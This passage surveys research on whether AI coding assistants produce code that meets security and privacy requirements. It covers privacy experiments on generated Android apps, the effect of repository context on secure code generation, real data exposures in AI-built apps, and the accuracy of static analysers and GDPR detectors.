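| Transmission | Sending an outside service more than the feature requires | 1–2 |
| Storage | Writing sensitive data to a log | 2–5 |
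| Storage | Leaving backups unrestricted | 20–28 |
| Storage | Keeping encryption keys in ordinary app storage | 2–3 |
| Storage | Storing fingerprints or other biometric data directly | 0 |
| Storage | Storing account data unencrypted | 3–6 |
| Retention | Keeping data with no expiry date | 1–8 |

In total, Gemini produced 46 risky instances, GPT-5.2 and Cursor 57 each, and Claude 59. The researchers then repeated the requests with their guidelines added, and every count fell to zero.

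### How far to trust the zero

The guidelines and the scoring come from the same ten scenarios. For example, the model is given a guideline to write backup rules, and the detector then checks the app's backup settings. The model is in effect told what will be scored, so the zero is weak evidence about privacy problems outside those scenarios. A sign-up form that asks for an unnecessary date of birth probably wouldn't be flagged, because the check on data acquisition looks for bulk retrieval from databases and similar sources.

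The detector can also miss risky code of the kinds it looks for. Liao and Xing checked samples of its findings in released apps and judged 71% to 100% of them correct, depending on the scenario, but they didn't estimate how many risky instances it missed. For the generated apps, they manually checked its findings, which would remove false alarms but wouldn't reveal everything it had overlooked.

It is also unclear from the results whether the apps still worked. A weather app can avoid mishandling location data by never asking for the user's location, but then it can't show the local weather. The researchers would have had to run functional tests on both sets of apps to rule this out.

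Thirty apps per tool is also a small sample. Even if the requests had been chosen at random, seeing no failures in 30 apps would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The experiment didn't test a general reminder to minimise data, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the detail in the guidelines.

Backups account for 43% to 49% of each tool's risky instances. Android backs up an app's data unless the developer says otherwise, so a model that writes nothing about backups produces the risky result. Liao and Xing conclude that the models learned risky practices from existing apps, but Android's default alone could explain much of the backup count. Unrestricted backup isn't always a legal problem. It doesn't harm privacy in an app that stores only a colour preference, and users of a diary app may want everything backed up.

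The experiment is still good evidence that models can follow concrete privacy rules when they build a small app from scratch. Following rules in existing projects may be harder. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested coding agents on 823 written policies from 12 software projects and found that the agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied. These were the projects' own rules for contributors, not privacy rules, and the experiments varied how the agents received them, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

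Some of the 31 guidelines also leave open what counts as "required", which is the hardest decision. One is to build network requests "with only required fields", and another is to avoid permanent device identifiers "unless required". An assistant can follow these rules only if it knows what the product requires. For the online shop, somebody who knows how it delivers its parcels would have to replace "required fields" with name, street, city and postcode.

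### Other experiments on privacy in generated code

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) comes closest to a second test. Its publisher, Vanta, sells compliance software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The study measured generated code against SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect customers' data. One of its four tasks was a program for uploading documents along with the user's name and email address. Three Claude models each wrote this program twice, once from a plain request and once with an added sentence saying the data were sensitive and SOC 2 applied.

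Given the plain request, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 met 50% of the items on Vanta's checklist and Opus 5 met 75%. With the extra sentence, all three met 92% to 100%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 provided for deleting old data only when the request included the extra sentence. Two of the three programs from the plain request let anyone download users' documents without logging in, and one of these also had a page that returned every stored name and email address. The programs written with the extra sentence had neither flaw. None of the six programs wrote email addresses to a log, although the researchers had expected about an even chance that at least one would.

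The improvement of 25 to 50 percentage points is large, but it comes from one attempt per model and version. Vanta wrote the checklist and judged the code by reading it. The checklist left out consent and people's rights over their data, which Vanta considered organisational commitments that one program can't fulfil. It therefore measured mainly whether the code protected and disposed of the data, and didn't cover whether the company should have collected the data.

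Some research has studied consent, though not in code. *From Legal Text to Tech Specs* (2025) used a model to find descriptions of software features that broke the CCPA's consent rules and to propose changes, but judging whether the changes satisfied the law remained hard. In *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026), models wrote the risk assessments that the GDPR requires for some kinds of processing. They often left out data minimisation, storage limits and people's rights. They generally did better with extra guidance than with mainly the legal text, which fits the Android result, where models also benefited when someone had spelled out what the law involves.

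Other papers on privacy and code address different questions. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) examines whether models reveal personal data memorised during training. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) classifies security problems in the logging code of real projects, and *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) tests tools that look for GDPR violations in existing code.

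The evidence on privacy is far thinner than the evidence on security. One security study tested 380,800 generated programs, while the Android privacy experiment produced 240 apps and Vanta's upload task produced six programs. Neither privacy test covered health or payment rules, or whether generated code can erase one person's data from every place that holds them. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), a study of where developers look for privacy information, also describes a significant gap in research on how AI-assisted code affects privacy compliance. Researchers could help fill it with the deletion task by Horstmann and colleagues. They could give the same health app to a coding agent, ask it to remove one user, and check whether that user's data are still in the backups.

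## What does an assistant not know about the system it writes for?

A coding assistant often doesn't know who is allowed to see which data, because the answer depends on code in other files, server settings or decisions that nobody wrote down. Supplying the missing facts helps only partly. In *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026), giving six models the project code that mattered for a task's security raised the share of attempts that both worked and resisted an attack from 12.6% to 24.8%, but most of the working programs were still open to attack.

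### Sources, sinks and trust boundaries

Security engineers often analyse a program by following its data. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, such as a web form. A sink is an operation that can do damage if it receives the wrong data, such as a database query. Between the two there should be a check that rejects dangerous input or makes it harmless. In the message log, the incoming message is the source, writing to the log is the sink, and the line that removes line breaks is the check.

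Data cross a trust boundary when they pass from a part of the system that outsiders can influence to a part that relies on them being safe. A user's browser is outside the boundary because the user can change anything it sends, while the server's own record of who has logged in is inside. In one coding session that Bappy and colleagues observed, an assistant wrote code for updating a user's profile that took the user's ID from the request instead of the login record. Anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending that person's ID.

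Static analysis can trace many dangerous flows with rules written in advance, since no application should let a stranger's text alter a database query. But access rules are different in every application. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) describe authorisation as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on resource *r*. They ran CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used analysis tools, on 30 published access-control flaws, and neither found any.

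### Returning an order by its number

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an assistant to "add an endpoint that returns an order by its number". An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests. The assistant might write this:

```
@app.get("/orders/<int:number>")
@login_required
def get_order(number):
    order = Order.query.filter(
        Order.number == number
    ).first_or_404()
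    return order.to_dict()
```

The second line rejects requests from anyone who hasn't logged in. The function then finds the order and returns all its fields. A functional test that logs in as a customer and requests that customer's own order will pass. But a customer who changes 4817 to 4818 in the URL gets someone else's name, address and purchases.

The order number itself is harmless, because it has to be a whole number and can't alter the query. The function fails because it never compares the order's owner with the person asking. One more condition fixes that:

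```
    order = Order.query.filter(
        Order.number == number,
        Order.customer_id == current_user.id
    ).first_or_404()
```

The original function would be safe in a warehouse tool where only packers can log in and every packer may see every order. It could also be safe in a shop whose database hides other customers' rows by itself, a feature called row-level security. The corrected function, on the other hand, could be wrong for a shop whose support staff need to look up customers' orders, because they would find nothing. A correct answer depends on facts like these:

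| Fact | Where an assistant might find it |
|---|---|
| Each order belongs to one customer | In the repository, where the code defines an order |
| Which staff may see customers' orders | Partly in the repository, if it defines staff roles; otherwise in a staff handbook or a manager's head |
| Whether the database checks ownership itself | In the live database's settings, and in the repository only if the team keeps a copy there |
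| Which fields are personal, and which the page needs | Field names are in the repository; the need for them may be in a design document |
| Where the server logs its responses, and who reads the logs | In deployment settings or the account of an outside logging service |
| Whether someone who receives a gift may see the order | Possibly nowhere, if nobody has decided |

An assistant that finds the definition of an order in a shop's code could reasonably guess that only the order's owner may read it, which is right for most shops. It has much less basis for guessing what support staff may see. Details about personal fields and logs also matter for the GDPR's rules on purpose and retention.

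### What an assistant can see

Unlike an autocomplete tool, a coding agent can search the repository for words and file names, open the results and follow references to other files. This works well for finding the code that defines an order, which probably has "order" in its name. But a search for "order" can miss the rule that limits access to orders, because that rule may be in shared code that runs before every request and doesn't contain the word.

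Most large projects are too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The median project in the study by Yu and colleagues has 86,000 lines of code, or about 1.1 million tokens (words and word fragments). Only 6% would fit into a context window of 128,000 tokens. An agent therefore has to choose what to read, and it can easily choose wrongly if it doesn't know that a rule exists.

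Security code is also spread widely through a project. For *Security Is More Than a Library Call* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), Hermann spent about six months reading more than two million lines from nine large Java systems and marking the code that implements security features such as login, encryption and access control. The marked code came to 183,395 lines, roughly 9% of the total, in 19,712 places. The share varied from 0.3% in the data platform Hudi to about 40% in the server of the messaging app Signal.

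Access control was especially widespread in some of the systems. Most of the security functionality was the projects' own code, though it often called outside libraries, so searching for the names of well-known security libraries would miss much of it. The researchers tended to mark a line as security-related when in doubt, so the 9% may be a little high, but an agent would still have to look in many places.

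### Experiments with repository context

Early benchmarks on real repositories showed that models struggled, but not whether missing context was the reason. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 120 tasks that involved filling in code removed from web projects. Every model received the incomplete file, the project's README and other files that software had selected for similar wording. No model reached 50 out of 100 for security, as measured by static analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.7 for security but 91.6 for quality, which required only that its code fit into the project and pass basic checks.

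*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025; first released as *SecureAgentBench*) let agents explore the repositories themselves. Each of its 105 C and C++ tasks starts from the version of a project just before a human programmer introduced a flaw. The projects average 555,000 lines. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of tasks. All the agents had the same access to the code, so the result doesn't show whether they had trouble finding the facts they needed or trouble using them.

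*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) contains 318 tasks that each require filling a gap in a C or C++ function. Models working alone received the five most similar functions from the project, while agents could explore the whole repository. With GPT-5, the agent program OpenHands raised the share of functional solutions from 54.1% to 79.6%, and the share that were both functional and secure from 39.3% to 51.3%. However, the insecure share of functional solutions also rose, from 27% to 36%.

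That pattern doesn't hold for every model. Across all 15 agents, an average of about 33% of working solutions were insecure, compared with 36% for the same models without an agent. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents mainly improve functionality. The averages support this in that agents solved many more tasks, but their working solutions were only slightly more likely to be secure. Agents can also use tools to revise their code, so access to the repository may not explain all the gains.

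Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of context by changing only the project code supplied with each task and request. They took 145 tasks from 51 projects, most of them involving memory-handling or injection flaws. The models had to rewrite a missing piece of one file, and only one version of the request included a reminder about security. Each program then had to pass functional tests and resist a working attack. Six models made three attempts at each task under each of 19 conditions, producing 49,590 programs. The table shows six of the conditions.

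| What the model received besides the request | Functional | Functional and secure | Working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the file to edit | 56.9% | 12.6% | 78% |
| The file and a security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 75% |
| The file and as much of the project as fits in 128,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% | 80% |
| The file and code that Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% | 74% |
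| The file and automatically traced paths from sources to sinks, with their checks | 61.2% | 18.1% | 70% |
| The file and the relevant security code, as identified by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 60% |

None of the 11 methods designed to find functionally useful code improved security significantly, although the study could have missed gains smaller than about 5.6 percentage points. Simply adding more of the project didn't improve security at all. Tracing data flows did better with far less text (about 4,000 tokens on average) and achieved just under half the gain from the experts' selection.

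The difference was largest for access control, where the right answer nearly always depends on a rule specific to the project. When given only the file to edit, the models produced working and secure code in 2.0% of attempts at these 25 tasks. Tracing data flows raised this to 9.3%, and the experts' selection raised it to 17.6%.

### Useful and misleading code

Some project code makes an assistant's output less secure. Yu and colleagues added one insecure example from the same project to the code that experts had selected, which already contained the correct check. The share of programs that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points, so the content of the example mattered more than the extra text. Vechev's agents similarly copied flaws from neighbouring applications.

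In an example from the image library libjpeg-turbo, the security of the generated code depended on the context the model was given. The task was to read the dimensions of a GIF image. Other parts of the library reject images with a width or height of zero, but the request didn't mention this case. Four methods of selecting context didn't include such a check, and the code GPT-5.4 wrote from that context passed the functional tests but failed on a zero-width GIF every time. A fifth method happened to include the check for Targa images, another format. The model reproduced it, and its code was secure in every run.

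In a task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, the models had to write part of a page for amending a patient's record. The most similar code was misleading because similar pages had no permission check, and the correct permission appeared only in another file. When the models were given only the file to edit, none of 18 attempts was secure. Methods that looked for useful or similar code produced at most three secure attempts, tracing data flows produced six, and providing the code the experts selected produced 12. In four of the remaining attempts with the experts' selection, the code checked the permission only after processing the request.

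Coding agents often miss the relevant check too. Yu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with two models and Claude Code with one. The agents came across the relevant security code in only 27% to 36% of runs, even though they read 16 to 26 times as much project code as the retrieval methods provided. About 71% of their searches concerned functionality, such as a file format, and 9% security.

When an agent saw the relevant code and used it, 34.5% of runs were secure, compared with 12.7% when the agent never saw it. Easier tasks could explain some of this difference, since the researchers didn't control what the agents found. Agents didn't use the code in 41% of the runs where they saw it, and only 15.8% of those runs were secure. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may search better. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, found the login code it needed to protect Home Assistant's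 error log.

### Applications without access rules

Missing access rules have exposed real users' data in applications built with AI. Several known cases involve Supabase, a hosted database service that a web page can query directly from the visitor's browser. The page contains a key that any visitor can read. This is safe if row-level security rules limit what the key can access. Without such rules, anyone can use the key to read the tables and sometimes change them.

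In March 2025, Matt Palmer found this problem in an application built with Lovable, which creates web applications from written requests. Changing one request from the page returned the email addresses of about 500 users (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 applications in Lovable's showcase and tried similar changes. It found 303 endpoints with inadequate access rules across 170 applications, 10.3% of those it checked. The script didn't log in or look beyond the home pages, so it could have missed others. The showcase wasn't a random sample of Lovable applications, and Palmer worked for Replit, a competing coding service.

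Palmer attributes the flaw to Lovable's implementation and says that the generated applications could have weak rules unless the user asked for better ones. Lovable disputes that it was at fault and says that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the application's data, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Customers who had never heard of row-level security were unlikely to ask for better rules.

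Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was right. A rule that lets everyone read all orders would pass such a check. Judging the rule would require knowing who was supposed to see the orders.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar gap in early 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, the security company that reported the flaw, describes a Supabase database with no row-level security. Outsiders could edit posts and read 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for other services. Fortune (2026) also reported the findings.

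Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the code, so an assistant probably contributed to the flaw. But Wiz doesn't report what the founder asked for or who configured the database, so it isn't clear whether an assistant omitted the rules without being asked to. Wiz traced the exposure to a single configuration setting, yet the repair took several rounds over about three hours. The first fixes stopped outsiders from reading sensitive tables, but they could still edit posts, and Wiz then found more exposed tables.

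Two other reports, both second-hand, suggest that the problem continued. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an application from February 2026 whose reversed login check admitted anonymous visitors and blocked logged-in users, exposing 18,697 user records. An ordinary functional test should have caught this mistake, unlike a missing ownership check. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports that researchers examined 159,041 Lovable applications and found about 4,000 (2.5%) leaking data. This rate is lower than Palmer's 10.3%, but it doesn't show an improvement because the samples differed.

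### Code and data that companies withhold

Sometimes an assistant lacks a fact because a developer or employer deliberately withheld it. Many assistants run on their providers' computers, so using them means sending code to another company. AL-Maamari (2025) recounts in *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* that Samsung banned ChatGPT after leaks of confidential code. The practitioners Pan and colleagues interviewed had similar worries, and some developers surveyed by Madampe and colleagues used made-up data instead of real data. If a made-up customer table leaves out a date of birth that is in the real one, the assistant won't know to keep it out of a response.

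AL-Maamari compared the privacy terms of five assistants in mid-2025, using 14 criteria that a legal expert and a data protection officer had reviewed. Google Gemini scored highest, at 89 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT models lowest, at 68. All the services except Anthropic's Claude used code from their consumer or free versions for training unless the user opted out. Four of the five left it to users to keep passwords and other secrets out of their requests. Business contracts often gave stronger protection, such as a promise not to store requests or train on them.

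The scores measure what the companies promised rather than what they did, and the terms may have changed since. They still help explain why an employer might allow an assistant only under a business contract, or bar it from some repositories.

A company can run a smaller model on its own computers, but smaller models usually solve fewer problems. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, let a small local agent keep the repository and ask a larger remote model for advice. They trained the agent to reveal less in its questions:

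1. The untrained agent repaired software faults and consulted the remote model along the way. The researchers kept questions from successful repairs.
2. Another model rewrote each question, replacing private names with descriptions. It might describe "a cache key for each user" instead of giving the key's name.
3. The researchers returned the repair to the moment of the question, sent the rewritten version and let the agent continue.
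4. They kept the rewrite only if it revealed fewer private names and the finished repair passed its tests.
5. They trained the local agent on these rewrites and on steps from successful repairs.

The average number of private names in a question fell from 4.42 to 1.20. The number of five-token stretches of code copied word for word fell less, from 8.4 to 5.9 per question. On a benchmark of 500 real software faults, the share the agent repaired rose from 24.6% to 37.6%. Most of that gain came from the training, since the trained agent repaired 36.2% without any outside help.

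Telling the untrained agent to protect private information made it ask fewer questions, but the questions it did ask revealed no less on average. A simpler program that replaced the names it recognised with placeholders cut the average to 0.97 private names without reducing the untrained agent's success rate, although it still sent the surrounding code. Jiang and colleagues counted only text that appeared word for word in a question, so the provider might still infer private details. They also didn't test whether the repaired code was secure, and a description that hides a permission's name could leave out who is supposed to have it.

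### Would longer context and better search be enough?

Better search can solve much of the problem when the fact is in the repository. Duarte and colleagues built a procedure that lists an application's routes (the addresses at which it accepts requests), works out what each route should guarantee and looks for a request that would break the guarantee. Agents using this procedure found 19 of the 30 access-control flaws, while an agent with the same model but no procedure found three. The applications have a median of 220 routes, and without a list an agent can easily overlook some. An AI model that reviewed the procedure's findings confirmed 51% of them, so the method also produces many doubtful warnings.

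Longer context alone is less promising. Providing up to 128,000 tokens of project code didn't improve security in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, perhaps because larger selections contain more insecure examples as well as more checks. Placing a check in the middle of a 64,000-token context also lowered the share of programs that were both functional and secure by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points in a 4,000-token context. Future models may handle long texts better, but they would still have to distinguish the project's rules from its mistakes.

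An assistant may be unable to tell from code alone whether a missing access check is a mistake, because code shows what a program enforces and not always what its owners intended. If none of a shop's order pages checks who owns an order, the shop may want all its users to see every order, or its programmers may have made the same mistake on every page. Even if the assistant finds all the pages, it can't tell which explanation is right.

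In 137 of the 145 tasks that Yu and colleagues tested, experts judged that the security requirement followed from the request, the file or other relevant project code. But the tasks come from published flaws that someone had already fixed, and few concern access control. A new feature is more likely than these tasks to need a rule that nobody has written yet.

Some of the facts an assistant lacks are recorded outside the repository, and a company could let an agent read them in its database settings, staff handbook or logging configuration. An agent with access to Moltbook's database settings could have seen that row-level security was off. But a company may be least willing to send these materials to an outside provider, and every extra permission gives the agent more data it could leak.

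If a shop has never decided whether a gift recipient may see the order, the assistant can't find the answer by searching. It can ask, or it can choose the stricter rule and say so. Letting only the buyer see the order may be wrong, but the recipient will probably complain, and the shop can then change the rule. If the endpoint instead shows orders to everyone who logs in, the shop may not hear about it until someone has copied them.

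## Can compliance be judged from the generated code alone?

A reviewer can check only some security and privacy requirements from the generated code alone. An encryption key written into a program is visible in the code, but a company's reason for collecting a phone's identification number usually isn't. Automatic checkers also miss many flaws that the code does contain. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the analysis tool CodeQL with human reviewers on 1,080 programs generated by GPT-4o. CodeQL flagged only 34% of the programs that the reviewers found vulnerable, and a third of its warnings were wrong.

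### What someone would have to look at

| Evidence | Example of a requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A line of code | The program must not contain a fixed encryption key | Read the line that sets the key |
| One run on an attack input | A link on a web page must not run a script | Save a link that begins with `javascript:` and inspect the resulting page |
| A comparison of runs | Login must not reveal which usernames exist | Time login attempts for different names |
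| A trace through the whole system | The program must never encrypt two messages with the same key and nonce | Follow every use of the key |
| Facts outside the code | The app may read the phone's ID only if the company has a lawful reason | Find out what the company does with the ID and what users agreed to |

Flaws in a single line of code are the easiest to check for. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) lists several, including fixed keys and random number generators that aren't safe for encryption.

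Other flaws show up when the program runs on the right input. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that worked on Wagtail, a system for editing websites. It wrote the function that turns an editor's links into HTML, which copied outside addresses into the page unchecked. An address that begins with `javascript:` contains a script that runs in the browser of anyone who clicks the link, so an attacker with an editor's account could act as an administrator who clicked it. One test with such an address exposes the flaw. In a web session library, another agent's code read each session's creation time and maximum age but never compared them, so a stolen login cookie would have worked indefinitely. A test with an expired cookie reveals this.

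The nonce in the table is a number that a program must use only once with each encryption key. If two messages share a nonce and a key, an attacker may be able to forge other messages. Each encryption call can look correct by itself. The Rust compiler checks that the nonce has the right length but, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, can't detect whether another call has already used it. To check for reuse, someone has to trace the key through the whole system, including restarts and other servers that share it. Erasing a customer's data requires a similar search through logs and backups.

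For facts outside the code, *GDPR-Bench-Android* gives a one-line example:

```
String deviceId = telephonyManager.getDeviceId();
```

A line of code that reads a phone's ID could be part of a lawful security feature or of a scheme to track people without consent. More of the code might show a consent screen and the address that receives the ID, but not what the recipient's contract allows the recipient to do with it.

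### Why a timing leak needs two runs

The Django password check from SusVibes shows why some requirements need a comparison. Checking a password is deliberately slow, but the agent's `verify_password()` returned immediately for accounts with no usable password, perhaps because their owners log in through another service. Suppose an attacker tries three names with a wrong password. The times here are invented, but the pattern is the one Zhao and colleagues describe.

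| Name | Account | Answer | Secure version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anna | Ordinary account | Refused | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| boris | No usable password | Refused | 200 ms | 5 ms |
| carla | No such account | Refused | 200 ms | 200 ms |

Both versions always give the correct answer, but with the agent's version, an attacker can tell from the quick refusal that boris has an account. Knowing this helps the attacker send him fraudulent emails or try passwords leaked from other sites.

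A tester who sees only the attempt for boris sees a correct answer returned after 5 milliseconds. The speed alone is harmless, because an attacker would learn nothing from the time if every attempt took 5 milliseconds. An attacker who knows the code can interpret a single fast answer, but only by knowing how long other attempts take.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider developed a general theory of such requirements and called them hyperproperties. They describe a program by the set *T* of all its possible runs, or traces. An ordinary requirement corresponds to a set *P* of acceptable runs, and the program meets it if every run is acceptable by itself. A hyperproperty corresponds to a collection *H* of acceptable sets of runs, and the program meets it if its runs, taken together, form one of those sets:

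$$\text{ordinary requirement: } T \subseteq P \qquad\qquad \text{hyperproperty: } T \in H$$

For login, the requirement is roughly that two runs with the same input from the attacker take the same time, whichever accounts exist:

$$\text{for all } t_1, t_2 \in T:\quad \text{input}(t_1)=\text{input}(t_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{time}(t_1)\approx \text{time}(t_2)$$

No set *P* of acceptable single runs can express this. A server that answers every attempt quickly leaks nothing, and neither does one that answers every attempt slowly, so *P* would have to contain both the quick runs and the slow ones. But then a server that is quick for some accounts and slow for others would also pass, even though its response times leak information about the accounts.

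Two runs are enough in principle to show the leak, but network delays vary, so a tester has to repeat the measurements many times. The project's own security test seems to avoid timing. Its name, `test_make_password_calls()`, suggests that it checks whether the function does the dummy work that slows the answer down. Such a check needs only one run and gives the same result every time, but it could miss a time difference with another cause.

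A reviewer could also spot the early return by reading the code, but it looks like a sensible shortcut to anyone who doesn't know that another part of the login process delays the response when a username doesn't exist.

### How many flaws static analysis finds

Recall and precision measure a checker's accuracy. Recall is the share of flawed programs that the checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are flawed.

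The low detection rate for Copilot code mentioned earlier (CodeQL flagged 18% of programs, against 74% for human inspectors) comes from SecurityEval, a set of programming tasks that Mohammed Latif Siddiq and Joanna Santos published in 2022. Even if all its warnings were right, CodeQL caught only a quarter of the flaws. CyberSecEval, a benchmark that Meta released in 2023, uses its own detector, which had a recall of 79% against manual labels, according to Santos de Moura and colleagues. The two tools examined different programs, so the figures don't show how much better Meta's detector is.

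Newer measurements vary even more. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers labelled ten GPT-4o programs for each of 108 Python tasks, looking only for the weakness that the task targeted. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Lunghi, Djire and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs by three models. They compared the warnings with the results of security tests on the SecEvalPlus benchmark, live attacks on BaxBench, and another language model's security judgments on RiskyPy.

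| Study | Programs | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o code | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o code | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o code | Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus, three models | Semgrep or Bandit | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Semgrep or Bandit | 32% | 39% |
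| Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy, three models | Semgrep or Bandit | 80–94% | 48–61% |

Flagging programs at random would have produced similarly high precision on SecEvalPlus, because 62% to 87% of all the working programs there were insecure. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 39% of the flagged applications and 41% of all working ones, so a warning did not help predict whether an application was open to attack. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which one of the tools had flagged a model's solution, which partly explains the high recall there. The tools also flagged most of the secure programs on that benchmark.

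A tool can estimate the overall share of secure programs accurately while misjudging many individual programs. Semgrep rated 60% of the GPT-4o programs secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%, but only because its missed flaws and false alarms roughly cancelled out. These errors would not be visible in a study that reported only the overall share.

Two tools can give opposite results on whether code has improved. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) had ten models write C and C++ code, once as an ordinary assistant and once as an assistant told to write secure code. CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in the ordinary code and 29 in the code meant to be secure. Snyk Code, a commercial analyser, found 10 and 12 respectively. The number of types is a poor measure of the number of flaws, but a researcher using only one of these tools could have concluded that the instruction helped or that it made the code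 worse, depending on the tool.

A fall in the number of warnings is also weak evidence that code is more secure. Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of using an analyser's warnings to guide a model. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only two.

### Why rules miss flaws and raise false alarms

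Most of these tools look for known patterns, so they have trouble detecting flaws caused by missing code. They can flag a dangerous function call, but they usually miss an absent permission check or comparison unless someone has written a rule for that particular omission.

Rules also struggle with protection that is present but inadequate. In one of Firouzi and Ghafari's examples, GPT-4o wrote code that sends visitors on to another page, but only if the address matches a pattern for `example.com`. The code might still accept this address:

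```
https://example.com@evil.com
```

Browsers treat the part of the address before the @ sign as a username and go to `evil.com`. Neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a problem. The program does check the address, so it would pass a rule that requires only a check.

General-purpose tools may also lack rules for a specialised field. Elsayed and colleagues had three models write 240 encryption programs in Rust, of which only 56 compiled. CodeQL reported two problems in those 56, both false alarms. The researchers' own checker, which has nine rules for encryption mistakes, flagged 57% of the programs, with no reported false alarms. But they designed the rules after seeing problems in early tests, and one rule covers poor error handling, which may be less serious than a repeated nonce.

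The same study explains a common false alarm. This code creates a nonce safely:

```
let mut nonce_bytes = [0u8; 12];
OsRng.fill_bytes(&mut nonce_bytes);
```

The first line creates twelve zero bytes, and the second replaces them with random values. A tool that examines only the first line will wrongly report a fixed nonce. The researchers' checker avoids this by following the variable to see whether the program overwrites it before use.

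More thorough tools trace data through the program but often assume that every path through the code is possible. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), this is meant to avoid missing flaws, but it also produces warnings about paths that the program can never take. For example, a program might put a visitor's text in a list, remove it, and then pass a different item to a dangerous operation. A tool that doesn't track the list's contents may report that the visitor's text reaches that operation.

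Other warnings are wrong only for a particular task. The most frequent Semgrep warning on BaxBench flags servers that accept connections from any network address. That can be a risk on a developer's laptop, but the BaxBench tasks required it because the tests couldn't reach the server otherwise.

Even the labels used to grade these tools can be doubtful. For RiskyPy, two engineers with seven and eight years' experience judged whether 50 programs were secure, and they agreed on only 33. One called 30 of the programs secure, and the other called 17 secure. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost perfectly on the programs that both of them checked, probably because they had the easier task of deciding whether one named weakness was present. Judging whether code is secure also requires deciding which attacks matter.

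### Detecting GDPR violations in code

Detecting privacy violations is even harder, judging by *GDPR-Bench-Android*. Its dataset contains 1,951 violations of 23 GDPR articles in 15 open-source projects. Three graduate researchers labelled the code, and an expert in technology and law checked the labels.

The researchers compared 11 methods. Eight were language models that received the code and a short description of each article. The others were a set of fixed rules, a method that gave a model similar examples from the dataset, and an agent that could look up articles, search the code and run simple checks. Each method received a file, a module (such as a class) or a few lines of code, and had to name the articles the code violated. The table shows how often the first article named was correct.

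| Method | File | Module | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 17.38% | 17.13% | 50.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.55% | 9.38% | 27.44% |
| Fixed rules | 9.79% | 9.73% | 1.86% |
| GPT-4o with similar examples | 7.34% | 8.30% | 56.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.21% | 9.60% | 40.01% |
| GPT-4o alone | 3.86% | 4.53% | 57.45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.74% | 3.01% | 61.60% |

The agent did best on files and modules, where searching helps, and Qwen2.5-72B did best on short extracts. The fixed rules look for combinations, such as code that collects a device ID without a consent check, so they mostly failed on short extracts.

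The best score of 61.60% is less impressive than it seems. Article 6, which requires a lawful basis for processing, accounts for 442 of the 1,951 violations, which are spread across 887 distinct pieces of code. Always answering "Article 6" would be right 23% of the time if the benchmark counts each violation, or about 50% of the time if it counts each piece of code. The instructions also asked the models to list articles but not to put the most likely first, so the scores partly depend on the order in which a model happened to list them. When the methods had to name every article that a piece of code violated, the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 5.75% on a measure that combines precision and recall and gives every article equal weight.

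These results may not carry over to ordinary apps. More than half of the violations (1,044) come from a single piece of spyware, since the researchers chose surveillance tools to get clear violations. Because every labelled example is a violation, the accuracy figures don't measure how often a method would wrongly flag compliant code.

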